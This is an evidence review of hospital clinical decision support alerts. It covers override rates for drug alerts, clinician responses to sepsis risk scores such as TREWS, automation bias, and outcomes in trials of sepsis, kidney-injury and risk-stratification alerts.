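Only nine of the 17 papers gave figures, and each end of the 49% to 96% range comes from a single kind of alert. The 49% was the initial override rate in a five-year Boston study of alerts about definite drug allergies, and it rose to 73% during the study. The 96% is for medium-severity drug interaction alerts in primary care. The range leaves out some lower rates, such as 27% for the most serious overdose warnings at one hospital.

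The range summarises papers from 2000 to 2004 on several kinds of alert, but later authors have misreported both its source and its meaning. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, for example, credits it to a study by Phansalkar and applies it only to drug interaction alerts.

Newer figures are just as varied. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) covers the Mayo Clinic's hospitals but leaves out drug interaction and allergy alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a pop-up that recommended blood pressure treatment for people with kidney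 disease in a trial at 15 primary care clinics. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns warnings about ibuprofen-type painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly.

| Alerts | Period | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, Alabama | 2023 | 98.9% of 101,492 |
| Eight very frequent pop-ups, Mayo Clinic | January to June 2023 | 86% to 99% |
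| Most other pop-ups, Mayo Clinic | January to June 2023 | About 75% |
| Blood pressure treatment in kidney disease | 2021–22 | 59.6%, and 14.6% postponed |
| Painkillers and genes | 2020–24 | 37% of 2,361 |

In the painkiller study, prescribers overrode 60% of alerts about patients who had taken such drugs before and only about 4% of the others, so they were clearly considering the patient. But in Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts when the patient had already received the drug and 98.8% when there was no record of it. Masud and colleagues suspect that many of these overrides were automatic. Doctors there told the researchers that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to close it.

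The Alabama doctors had learned this from poor alerts. Only 9.7% of the alerts matched the drug on the patient's allergy list exactly, and the others concerned a related drug. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. That suggests the patient could tolerate it, although a record that a nurse gave the drug does not prove there was no reaction.

The software's logs can also undercount overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many doctors accepted an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. The study therefore counted an alert as overridden if an identical prescription followed within 48 hours.

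### How reviewers judge an override

An override rate does not show how many overrides were mistakes. To find out, researchers write criteria for each type of alert, take a sample of overrides and read the patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, in which the criteria usually came from published guidelines and the experience of a group of doctors, pharmacists and nurses.

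Suppose a doctor prescribes haloperidol, an antipsychotic, to a patient who already takes another drug that lengthens the QT interval, a measurement on a heart tracing. A long QT interval makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The software warns about the combination, and the doctor overrides it with the reason "will monitor". To judge the override, two reviewers independently look up the patient's QT interval from before the order and check whether the patient has tolerated the combination before. They then discuss any disagreement.

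Reviewers agree closely on whether an override was appropriate. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.79 and 0.97. But this shows only that two people can apply the same criteria consistently. If the criteria accept "will monitor" too easily as a reason for overriding, both reviewers will make the same mistake.

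Three of the studies applied this method to several types of alert. The table shows the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate.

| Reason for the alert | Outpatients, 2009–11 | Inpatients, 2009–12 | Intensive care, 2016–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | Not studied |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Poor kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
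| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 14.3% |

Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were mostly right in every setting, and overrides of age alerts were mostly wrong. The kidney row varies so much because the alerts changed. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, the inpatient study used an older, home-built system. The intensive care study was done at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston after the hospital replaced its home-built system with a commercial one. Under the old system, kidney alerts were closely tailored, and reviewers judged only 27% of intensive care overrides appropriate. In the new system, half of the kidney overrides were of warnings about potassium and other salts, which rarely mattered. Doctors were right to dismiss these warnings, so the share of appropriate overrides tripled even though the doctors' decisions had not improved.

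A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore mainly a sign of poor alerts. Overrides can also be rare but mostly wrong. In intensive care, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the age alerts, but reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides they examined to be wrong. Ancker and colleagues caution that a hospital that lowers its override rate has not necessarily reduced the number of wrong overrides.

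The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which overrides are sampled. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2% of 496 overridden drug interaction alerts in primary care were appropriate, but the researchers took eight from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that only 29.4% of 289 overrides were appropriate. Most of those concerned patients whose kidney function had dipped temporarily or was fluctuating.

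### Harm after an override

The intensive care study also looked for harm. Reviewers judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Patients received the drug in 1,636 of these cases, and other reviewers, who did not know the first verdicts, read the charts for injuries. They found 56 cases in which the drug had caused or might have caused harm, and considered it the definite cause in four.

Harm followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were about six times as high after an inappropriate override. This often-cited result is the best evidence that inappropriate overrides hurt patients, but the sixfold difference is probably an overestimate.

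Of the 50 events that reviewers rated as serious, 36 were long QT intervals, and the study counted any reading above 500 milliseconds as harm. Whether an override counted as appropriate also depended partly on the patient's QT interval before the order. Patients who started with a long interval were therefore more likely to have an override judged inappropriate and more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards, even if the new drug had little effect. The researchers did not adjust for the starting interval.

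The two rates also imply that about 13 of the 56 cases followed inappropriate overrides and about 43 followed appropriate ones. Most of the harm would therefore still have happened if doctors had obeyed every alert they wrongly overrode. Some of the other 43 patients needed the drug despite its risk, so their doctors could reasonably have prescribed it even though harm followed.

Older studies support the same conclusion. Three studies in the 2006 review measured harm, which followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Two of them also judged whether the harm was preventable, and preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. Poly and colleagues list both among five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased harm, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of preventable harm in the second study.

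### What staff do with sepsis alerts

*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of responses to a risk-score alert. TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis score that Johns Hopkins used at five hospitals in and around Maryland. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can open a page that explains an alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis now.

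The counts below come from *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, or were calculated by subtraction. They cover April 2018 to March 2020, when the software screened 469,419 hospital encounters. Henry and colleagues identified the sepsis cases afterwards by applying fixed criteria to the records.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
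|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Clinician dismissed the alert | 2,233 | 15,366 | 17,599 |
| Nobody recorded an evaluation | 412 | 2,936 | 3,348 |

Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Their judgment made the alerts considerably more informative, since 51% of the patients they confirmed had sepsis, compared with 13% of those whose alerts they dismissed and about 25% of all flagged patients. But 13% is still too high to treat a dismissal as proof that the patient is safe.

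Henry and colleagues examined 2,463 patients with sepsis whose alerts clinicians had evaluated within three hours and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger or lacked key symptoms of sepsis, the cases where a warning could add most. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night. Henry and colleagues suggest that busy staff may have found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to evaluate it and fill in the form.

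Clinicians also dismissed more alerts about patients who were severely ill in other ways. A patient with heart failure and low blood pressure already has an explanation for the abnormal readings, so the doctor may not look for another. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* found the opposite pattern for drug alerts in an emergency department, where doctors overrode 64% of all drug alerts but 57% of those about the sickest patients. Severe illness can therefore make clinicians more careful about a new prescription but less willing to accept a new diagnosis.

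Whether clinicians evaluated an alert promptly depended more on who received it than on the patient's condition. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely than others to evaluate an alert promptly, and clinicians who had recently used TREWS were also more likely to. Prompt evaluation was less likely when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

Other sepsis alerts have had very different response rates, partly because each hospital counts a different thing.

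| System | What counted as a response | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS, 2018–20 | Clinician recorded whether the patient had sepsis | 89% |
| COMPOSER, San Diego, December 2022 to April 2023 | Nurse chose a reason before closing the pop-up | About 94% |
| Ochsner Health, 14 hospitals, 2022 | Staff took an action from the alert | 8.7% in March, 12.2% in September |
| Epic Sepsis Model, one large health system, 2023 | Staff acknowledged the alert | 13% |

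COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis prediction system, alerts nurses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that nurses received 1.65 alerts each per month and that responses did not decline over five months, but each nurse saw only about eight alerts in that time. The response "Will Notify MD Immediately" also records only that the nurse intended to notify a physician.

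The Ochsner figures, from *Alert to Action*, exclude emergency departments and intensive care units. The article places the 12.2% in the top tenth of all Epic users, so even a hospital that does well on this measure may record no action on almost nine alerts in ten. The 13% comes second-hand from the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which cites workload and alert fatigue as causes, along with the model's errors. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that many doctors in training find sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

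None of these rates shows how many alerts nobody saw. TREWS recorded no evaluation for 3,348 flagged patients, but a clinician may have read the alert without answering it. Passive alerts are even harder to assess. At the Mayo Clinic, the software generated about 51 million alert events in six months, and the published override rates cover only the 3.7 million that were interruptive. The other 93% appeared passively or did not appear on any screen.

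### What a dismissal means when there is no order

A sepsis alert usually appears when no order is pending, so closing it can mean several things. One doctor may close it because she started antibiotics an hour earlier and has nothing left to do. Another may close the same alert for a different patient without looking at it. The log records both dismissals the same way.

Clinicians at Michigan had usually acted before patients met the sepsis criteria. A fair test of alert dismissals has to exclude patients whose clinicians had already acted. Henry and colleagues did this in one analysis of 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians evaluated the alerts for 3,035 of them (80%) within three hours.

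A dismissal may also be right when the clinician makes it and look wrong later. Clinicians responding to a TREWS alert judge whether the patient has sepsis now, whereas the researchers' criteria use the whole record. A patient with a mild infection at ten in the morning may have failing kidneys at midnight. The doctor who answered "no" at ten was correct, but the patient still needed another check that afternoon.

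Override rates can understate an alert's effect, because some clinicians dismiss an alert and then do what it recommends. In the trial that Samal and colleagues analysed, the pop-up came with a blood pressure drug and a blood test already ticked. Doctors overrode or postponed 74% of the 1,243 alerts, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again. They signed the blood test from inside the alert only about 9% of the time. Yet 49.9% of patients in the alert group received an order in line with the recommendations, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors saw no alert.

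A record that a clinician agreed with an alert is just as ambiguous. After adjustment, patients with sepsis whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours earlier than those whose clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it. The alert may have sped up treatment, but doctors who already suspected sepsis would have been quicker to confirm the alert and order antibiotics.

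### Obeying an alert that is wrong

Van der Sijs points out that cancelling or changing a correct order because of an alert is itself a medication error. Clinicians do this when they trust the software over sound judgment, which psychologists call automation bias, or when they want to avoid an argument or a delay. Automation bias also includes failing to look for a problem because no warning appeared, which would be a serious mistake with a score that misses as many cases as the original Epic Sepsis Model (ESM).

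Wrongly obeying an alert leaves even less evidence than wrongly overriding one. If a doctor gives an unnecessary antibiotic because of an alert, the log records an accepted alert, and a hospital that tracks override rates will count it as a success. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) list errors caused by technology among the gaps in research on drug safety in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*.

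In the blood pressure trial, Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor had apparently ordered the recommended drug through the alert by mistake. The drug was already ticked, so accepting it took less effort than declining it. One patient wrote to ask why the visit summary listed losartan, which the patient had never taken. The doctor replied that it may have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug. Samal and colleagues found the errors only because patients reported them, so there may have been more.

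The TREWS counts give an upper limit for how often automation bias leads clinicians to agree wrongly with a risk score. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 5,256 patients who did not later meet the criteria, about a quarter of all such patients whose alerts they evaluated. The true rate is probably far lower, because many of these patients must have looked septic, and early treatment may have prevented the organ damage that the criteria require.

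Pressure to follow a protocol could produce the same pattern. US hospitals report to the government on how they treat sepsis under a measure called SEP-1, which sets a standard bundle of tests and treatments. Emergency department clinicians, who deal with the bundle routinely, dismissed fewer TREWS alerts about patients with sepsis than other clinicians did. Henry and colleagues think the protocol may make them more willing to use the alert. That willingness could also lead a doctor to confirm a doubtful case because leaving it untreated would need more explaining. But emergency department clinicians also see more alerts and know less about each patient, which are good reasons to rely more on a warning.

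In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of what health professionals say about sepsis care, nurses and doctors described prediction software as a partner and considered the final decision their own. They valued their intuition and what they saw at the bedside, but also valued predictions when a patient's data were unclear. That is when a clinician has the least basis for noticing that the software is wrong. A nurse who believes the decision is hers may still find it hard to act on that belief if the alert requires her to call a doctor.

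An alert's design affects which mistake is easier to make. Engaging with a TREWS alert took more work than dismissing it, so tired staff would tend to dismiss it. The blood pressure alert included a prepared order, which hurried staff could accept by accident.

### Why hospitals require a response

Hospitals often require staff to respond to alerts, partly for safety, although letting staff ignore them could avoid some of these problems. Van der Sijs argues that asking doctors for a reason makes them reconsider a risky order and lets pharmacists see what they were thinking. The blood pressure trial suggests that requiring a response can also change behaviour. Its alert was a hard stop, which doctors had to accept, postpone or override.

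Another reason is regulation. Al Wahsh and colleagues asked a panel of more than 30 Mayo Clinic staff about eight pop-ups that produced a large share of overrides. The panel said four existed to meet regulatory requirements. Two reminded nurses to assess patients' needs before discharge, one prompted a dietitian's visit, and one concerned incomplete records of blood transfusions. Nurses overrode 86% of the first three and 96% of the last. The transfusion alert appeared even when staff could not complete the record during that encounter, so they could only override it.

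The hospital can then show that it reminded staff, but a forced click is weak evidence that anyone considered the patient. Another of the eight alerts asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they overrode it 98% of the time. Diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list triggered the alert, rather than the reason for admission, and the nurse could not order the assessment from it. The override rate mostly reflects this poor design rather than negligence.

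Staff also resent alerts that interrupt them before they can act on them. The blood pressure alert appeared when the patient's chart opened, and one doctor typed into the reason box, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". BPA (best practice advisory) is Epic's name for such an alert. Doctors could avoid giving a reason by choosing "remind me next visit", and some chose it at several visits in a row.

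### Tracing harm to an ignored alert

To blame an injury on an ignored alert, an investigator has to show that heeding it would have changed the treatment and that the change would have prevented the injury. Both are hard to show, even with the full chart. In the intensive care study, one patient had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode a drug interaction alert, and died a few days later. The order added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to the patient's usual ritonavir, an antiviral drug. But the patient's QT interval was already 535 milliseconds on admission, and staff had also started quetiapine for agitation. Reviewers concluded only that the override was possibly related to the arrest.

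Sepsis alerts usually involve no single drug to examine, and people die of sepsis even when they are treated promptly. If a doctor dismisses an alert at two o'clock and orders antibiotics at four, an investigator can attribute at most a two-hour delay to the dismissal, and cannot observe how that delay affected the patient.

Hospitals and national agencies collect incident reports, in which staff describe errors and near misses. Takizawa and colleagues searched a Japanese national database for reports from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned drugs and alerts. In 13 of the 66 they found, staff had bypassed or overridden an alert. The researchers interpreted these cases as a sign of alert fatigue. The reports show that such accidents happen, but a doctor who overrode an alert after mistakenly judging it irrelevant would look the same in them as one who had stopped reading alerts.

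The 13 reports also can't show how dangerous overriding is, because nobody knows how many overrides went unreported or did no harm. If two hospitals each report ten injuries after overrides, but one had 5,000 overrides and the other 100,000, the risk per override differs twentyfold. Reports rarely include alerts that worked, either. In the same researchers' survey, 39% of prescribing doctors said an alert had at some point helped them prevent a serious prescribing error.

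The number of reports may also be too low. Staff who never saw an alert can't report it, and those who clicked past one may not remember or may not want to say so. Alruwaili and colleagues cite an analysis of US safety reports which found that reporting systems regularly failed to attribute incidents to the record software. Investigators can check the software's log to see whether an alert appeared and who closed it, but even a complete log does not show what would have happened if the clinician had followed the alert. To find that out, researchers need to compare similar patients whose clinicians did and did not receive the alert.

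## Whether patients do better when the alerts are switched on

The fairest way to compare patients with and without alerts is to assign the alerts at random. If a hospital already alerts staff about everyone above a threshold, researchers can instead compare patients just above it with those just below. The weakest method is to compare death rates before and after the alerts began, because hospitals change in many other ways over the same period.

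Researchers usually report a crude death rate, the share of each group that died, and an adjusted effect, which estimates how much the death rates would have differed if the groups had been equally ill and treated in the same period. The two results can conflict, as they did in the largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert.

### A simple sepsis alert on 45 wards

In the SCREEN trial, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested a simple sepsis alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021. The software used qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient had at least two of the three within 12 hours, the software alerted the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required the bedside nurse and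 a physician to acknowledge the alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals also trained staff on how to respond.

The researchers ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which they put 45 wards in a random order and switched the alerts on in five more wards every two or three months until all had them. Until a ward got alerts, the software ran there in silent mode, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, an appraisal of the trial, gives the results for 60,055 patients.

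| Outcome | Alerts on (29,442) | Alerts off (30,613) | Adjusted effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 937 (3.2%) | 961 (3.1%) | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 862 (2.9%) | 844 (2.8%) | Relative risk 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Admission to intensive care | 1,753 (6.0%) | 1,550 (5.1%) | Odds ratio 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
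| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 296 (1.0%) | 188 (0.6%) | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis | 1,294 (4.5%) | 1,088 (3.6%) | Odds ratio 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 186 (0.6%) | 147 (0.5%) | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

Nearly the same share of patients died in both groups, but the adjusted risk of death was 15% lower with the alerts. Both can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows.

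| | Alerts off | Alerts on |
|---|---|---|
| Early months | 210 of 7,500 died (2.8%) | 60 of 2,500 died (2.4%) |
| Late months | 98 of 2,500 died (3.9%) | 248 of 7,500 died (3.3%) |
| Whole trial | 308 of 10,000 died (3.1%) | 308 of 10,000 died (3.1%) |

In both periods, about 15% fewer patients died on wards with alerts. The totals are equal because most patients with alerts were admitted in the later months, when more people were dying for reasons unrelated to the alerts. In SCREEN, the pandemic was probably one of those reasons, since 11.8% of patients in the alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of patients without alerts.

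Adjusting for time was therefore right, but the trial's main weakness is that its result depends on how well the statistical model made that adjustment. If the wards still waiting for alerts took more than their share of COVID-19 patients in the late months, the alerts would look better than they were. Some patients also moved between wards. On wards where the alerts were supposed to be silent, nurses still acknowledged alerts for 12% of flagged patients, which would make the measured effect too small.

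The size of the effect is also surprising. The adjusted result means one fewer death for every 206 patients, or about 143 fewer deaths in the alert group. But only 4,299 of those patients, about one in seven, triggered an alert. If the alerts helped only these patients, they prevented about 3 deaths per 100 flagged patients. Staff gave intravenous fluids within 12 hours to 14.4% of flagged patients on the alert wards and 6.8% on the silent wards, and they measured lactate in 14.2% and 10.3%. Those are modest changes for such a large drop in deaths. Some of the benefit may have come from earlier antibiotics or closer watching, and some may come from the statistical model.

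The alerts may also have done harm. Patients on the alert wards had more *C. difficile* infections, more dialysis and more emergency calls. *C. difficile* is a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, and 80.8% of flagged patients on the alert wards started a new antibiotic, compared with 72.2% on the silent wards. But new infections with drug-resistant bacteria were slightly less common with the alerts, which antibiotic overuse alone would not easily explain. Nobody has explained the extra dialysis. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* cautions that the extra emergency calls may not mean that more patients had cardiac arrests.

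Earlier randomised trials of sepsis alerts were much smaller. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven of them, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds of death were 16% lower with alerts, but the confidence interval ranged from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ein Alshaeba and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend sepsis screening, which international guidelines strongly recommend.

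The search that found the seven trials ended in June 2024, six months before the SCREEN results appeared. SCREEN has far more patients than those trials combined, so the randomised evidence that sepsis alerts save lives now comes largely from SCREEN. Deaths were about a third lower with a coloured icon in the CONCERN trial, but it tested a general deterioration score and has problems with how it counted deaths.

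### Kidney alerts that were right and did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden drop in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It usually causes no symptoms, but software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that laboratories routinely measure. Alerts for it involve no prediction and are nearly always correct, so they are a good test of whether accuracy is enough for alerts to help patients.

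*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 6,030 inpatients identified as having acute kidney injury at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. All but 11, who were included because of laboratory errors, had the condition. For half of the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the chart. It let them add the diagnosis to the record and linked to a set of orders for tests. A median of seven clinicians opened each patient's chart.

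Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without alerts had worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians reacted a little to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70% and 63%. They asked a kidney specialist to see about 24% of patients in each group.

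The overall result masked a difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with the alert died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without it (8.6%). After adjustment for how ill patients were initially, the risk of death there was 58% higher with the alert (8% to 131% higher). At the four teaching hospitals, 7.9% died with the alert and 9.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

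Wilson and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the extra deaths. Intravenous fluids can harm a patient whose kidneys can't clear them, but neither fluids nor signs of fluid overload explained the result. Drugs, specialist visits, the type of clinician who saw the alert, and the number of other alerts didn't explain it either. The researchers could only speculate that the alert may have distracted staff from more important problems, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being blamed for doing nothing. They also suggested that larger hospitals may have safeguards that catch the resulting mistakes, such as checks on drug doses.

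Chance is also a possible explanation. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. The two hospitals had a total of 92 deaths. However, their death rate without the alert matched the rate in the two years before the trial, so the comparison group's death rate was not unusually low. The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they considered the alert a minimal risk. The safety board didn't detect the problem during the trial because its analyses combined all the hospitals.

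The next Yale trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested a pop-up that prompted doctors to stop specific drugs. It enrolled 5,060 inpatients with acute kidney injury who were taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a common type of blood pressure drug, or a drug that reduces stomach acid. Doctors stopped at least one of these drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients with the alert and 55.9% without it. Worsening injury, dialysis or death followed in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it (relative risk 0.92, 0.83 to 1.01), so a small benefit is possible but not established.

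Even if the benefit is real, stopping the drugs can't fully explain it. The alert changed that decision for about 5 patients in 100. If stopping the drug had removed all their risk, the rate would have fallen by about 1.3 percentage points, but it fell by 2.2. The benefit was clearest among patients on stomach-acid drugs, but the researchers estimated that only about a tenth of it came from stopping those drugs.

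Doctors at a hospital in Nanjing, China, responded much more strongly to alerts. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) sent them a phone message with the test result and general treatment advice. Within two days, 82.6% of patients in the alert group had received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% of the others. Far more had urine tests and follow-up blood tests, and fewer received anti-inflammatory painkillers. Yet 19.9% of the alert group died in hospital and 18.8% needed dialysis, compared with 17.7% and 15.9% of the others. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither suggests a benefit. The trial's main weakness is that the researchers excluded more than half of the 4,536 patients after randomising them, because the software had flagged many who didn't meet the trial's criteria.

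Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no lower risk of death with alerts, but kidney injury was less likely to get worse and patients were more likely to receive dialysis. The analysis mixes study designs, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised trials alone.

### Scores for people at home

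Fewer randomised trials have tested population risk scores for people at home. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones et al., 2018) reports the PRISMATIC trial of PRISM, a Welsh score that uses 37 variables to estimate each registered patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission over the next year. The health service updates the scores monthly. It puts the highest-scoring 0.5% of each practice's patients in the top group and the next 4.5% in the group below. Doctors could then offer those patients home visits, early appointments or a review with other services.

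Thirty-two practices with 230,099 patients switched on PRISM in random order during 2013 and 2014. Emergency admissions were 0.17 per person per year with PRISM and 0.16 without it. After adjustment, admissions rose by about 1%, or one extra admission a year for every 200 people. Visits to emergency departments rose by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%, and health care cost £76 more per person (£46 to £106). Physical health scores in a postal survey improved slightly, but patients were a little less satisfied with their care.

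PRISM probably didn't cause all of this. Practices logged in about eight times each during the trial, mostly to print lists. About three-fifths of the extra cost came from the 80% of patients with the lowest scores, whom the practices had no reason to call in. The trial followed the same people throughout, so they were older in the PRISM phase, and the analysis may not have removed every effect of time. The practices also began receiving payments for reviewing high-risk patients, and the trial can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the software.

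The result is still a reason for caution about programmes that give practices a list and leave the rest to them. England committed £480 million to a similar scheme from 2014 to 2017. More than 95% of practices joined, and most of them used a risk score. Snooks and colleagues report that a planned national evaluation never took place.

The US Veterans Health Administration took a stricter approach with STORM, its opioid risk score. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* describes how medical centres widened their compulsory case reviews from the top 1% of scores to the top 5% at a randomly assigned date, either 9 or 15 months after a notice in March 2018. Researchers could then compare patients who scored between the top 1% and the top 5% at centres where their review was already compulsory with similar patients at centres where it was not yet.

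Strombotne and colleagues (2023) studied 44,042 such patients in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*. Patients covered by the requirement were about five times as likely to get a review, and their odds of dying within four months were 22% lower (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). But the researchers found no effect on overdoses, suicide-related events or the other serious events the score was meant to predict. Deaths might have fallen because the review teams noticed other problems, such as untreated heart disease. The fall may also have been partly luck.

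### Patients just above and just below a threshold

Stanford did not randomise its deterioration alerts, but their threshold allowed a comparison close to a randomised one, called regression discontinuity. A patient whose EDI reaches 66 and one whose EDI reaches only 64 are about equally ill, but only the first triggers an alert. If patients just above 65 do better than patients just below it, the alert is a likely reason, since nothing else about them should change abruptly at 65.

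There are too few patients at 64 and 66 to compare them alone, so researchers take everyone within some distance of the threshold and fit a line on each side for how the outcome changes with the score. In an invented example, the line below the threshold rises from 20% of patients needing urgent care at a score of 55 to 30% at the threshold of 65. The line above it starts at 20% at 65 and rises from there. The estimated effect of the alert is the gap between the lines at 65, a reduction of 10 percentage points.

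Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, a score of 65, using data from 963 patients on four medical units between January 2021 and November 2022. The outcome was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Patients at the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to have one of these if they triggered the alert. The confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The other patient characteristics they measured did not jump at 65, which supports the method.

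The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and someone with a score of 90 may be too ill for a huddle to make much difference. The software flagged about one in ten stays in the first year. If the alerts lowered every flagged patient's risk of escalation by 10.4 percentage points, the unit would have about one fewer escalation per 100 stays.

The outcome also includes calls to the response team, which are both a sign of trouble and a form of help. After meeting about a patient, a nurse and doctor may handle a problem themselves without calling the team. That may be good care, but it isn't the same as preventing a cardiac arrest. The main result did not include deaths.

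### Programmes compared without randomisation

Kaiser Permanente in northern California introduced its remote-nurse programme at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019, one or a few at a time. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* compares patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the programme to patients who reached it at hospitals that did not have the programme yet, where no alert was sent. The threshold was an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours, which produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of the patients who got worse.

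| | With the programme (15,487 stays) | Without it (28,462 stays) | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Intensive care after the alert | 17.7% | 20.9% | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |

The researchers estimated that the programme prevented 3 deaths for every 1,000 patients on the wards, or about 520 a year. Only the first three hospitals started the programme in random order, and the rest followed an order they had agreed on mostly for practical reasons. Hospitals also admitted fewer people over these years, which may have changed who was on the wards.

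Deaths hardly differed among the 504,889 stays in which the patient never reached the threshold (adjusted relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). This makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation, because such an improvement should have helped those patients too.

But the researchers couldn't find out how the programme worked. Vital-sign checks, treatments and changes in patients' wishes about resuscitation were much the same with and without it, though patients were less likely to die without having been referred for palliative care. The researchers acknowledge that a wider change in the hospitals' culture could explain the lower death rate.

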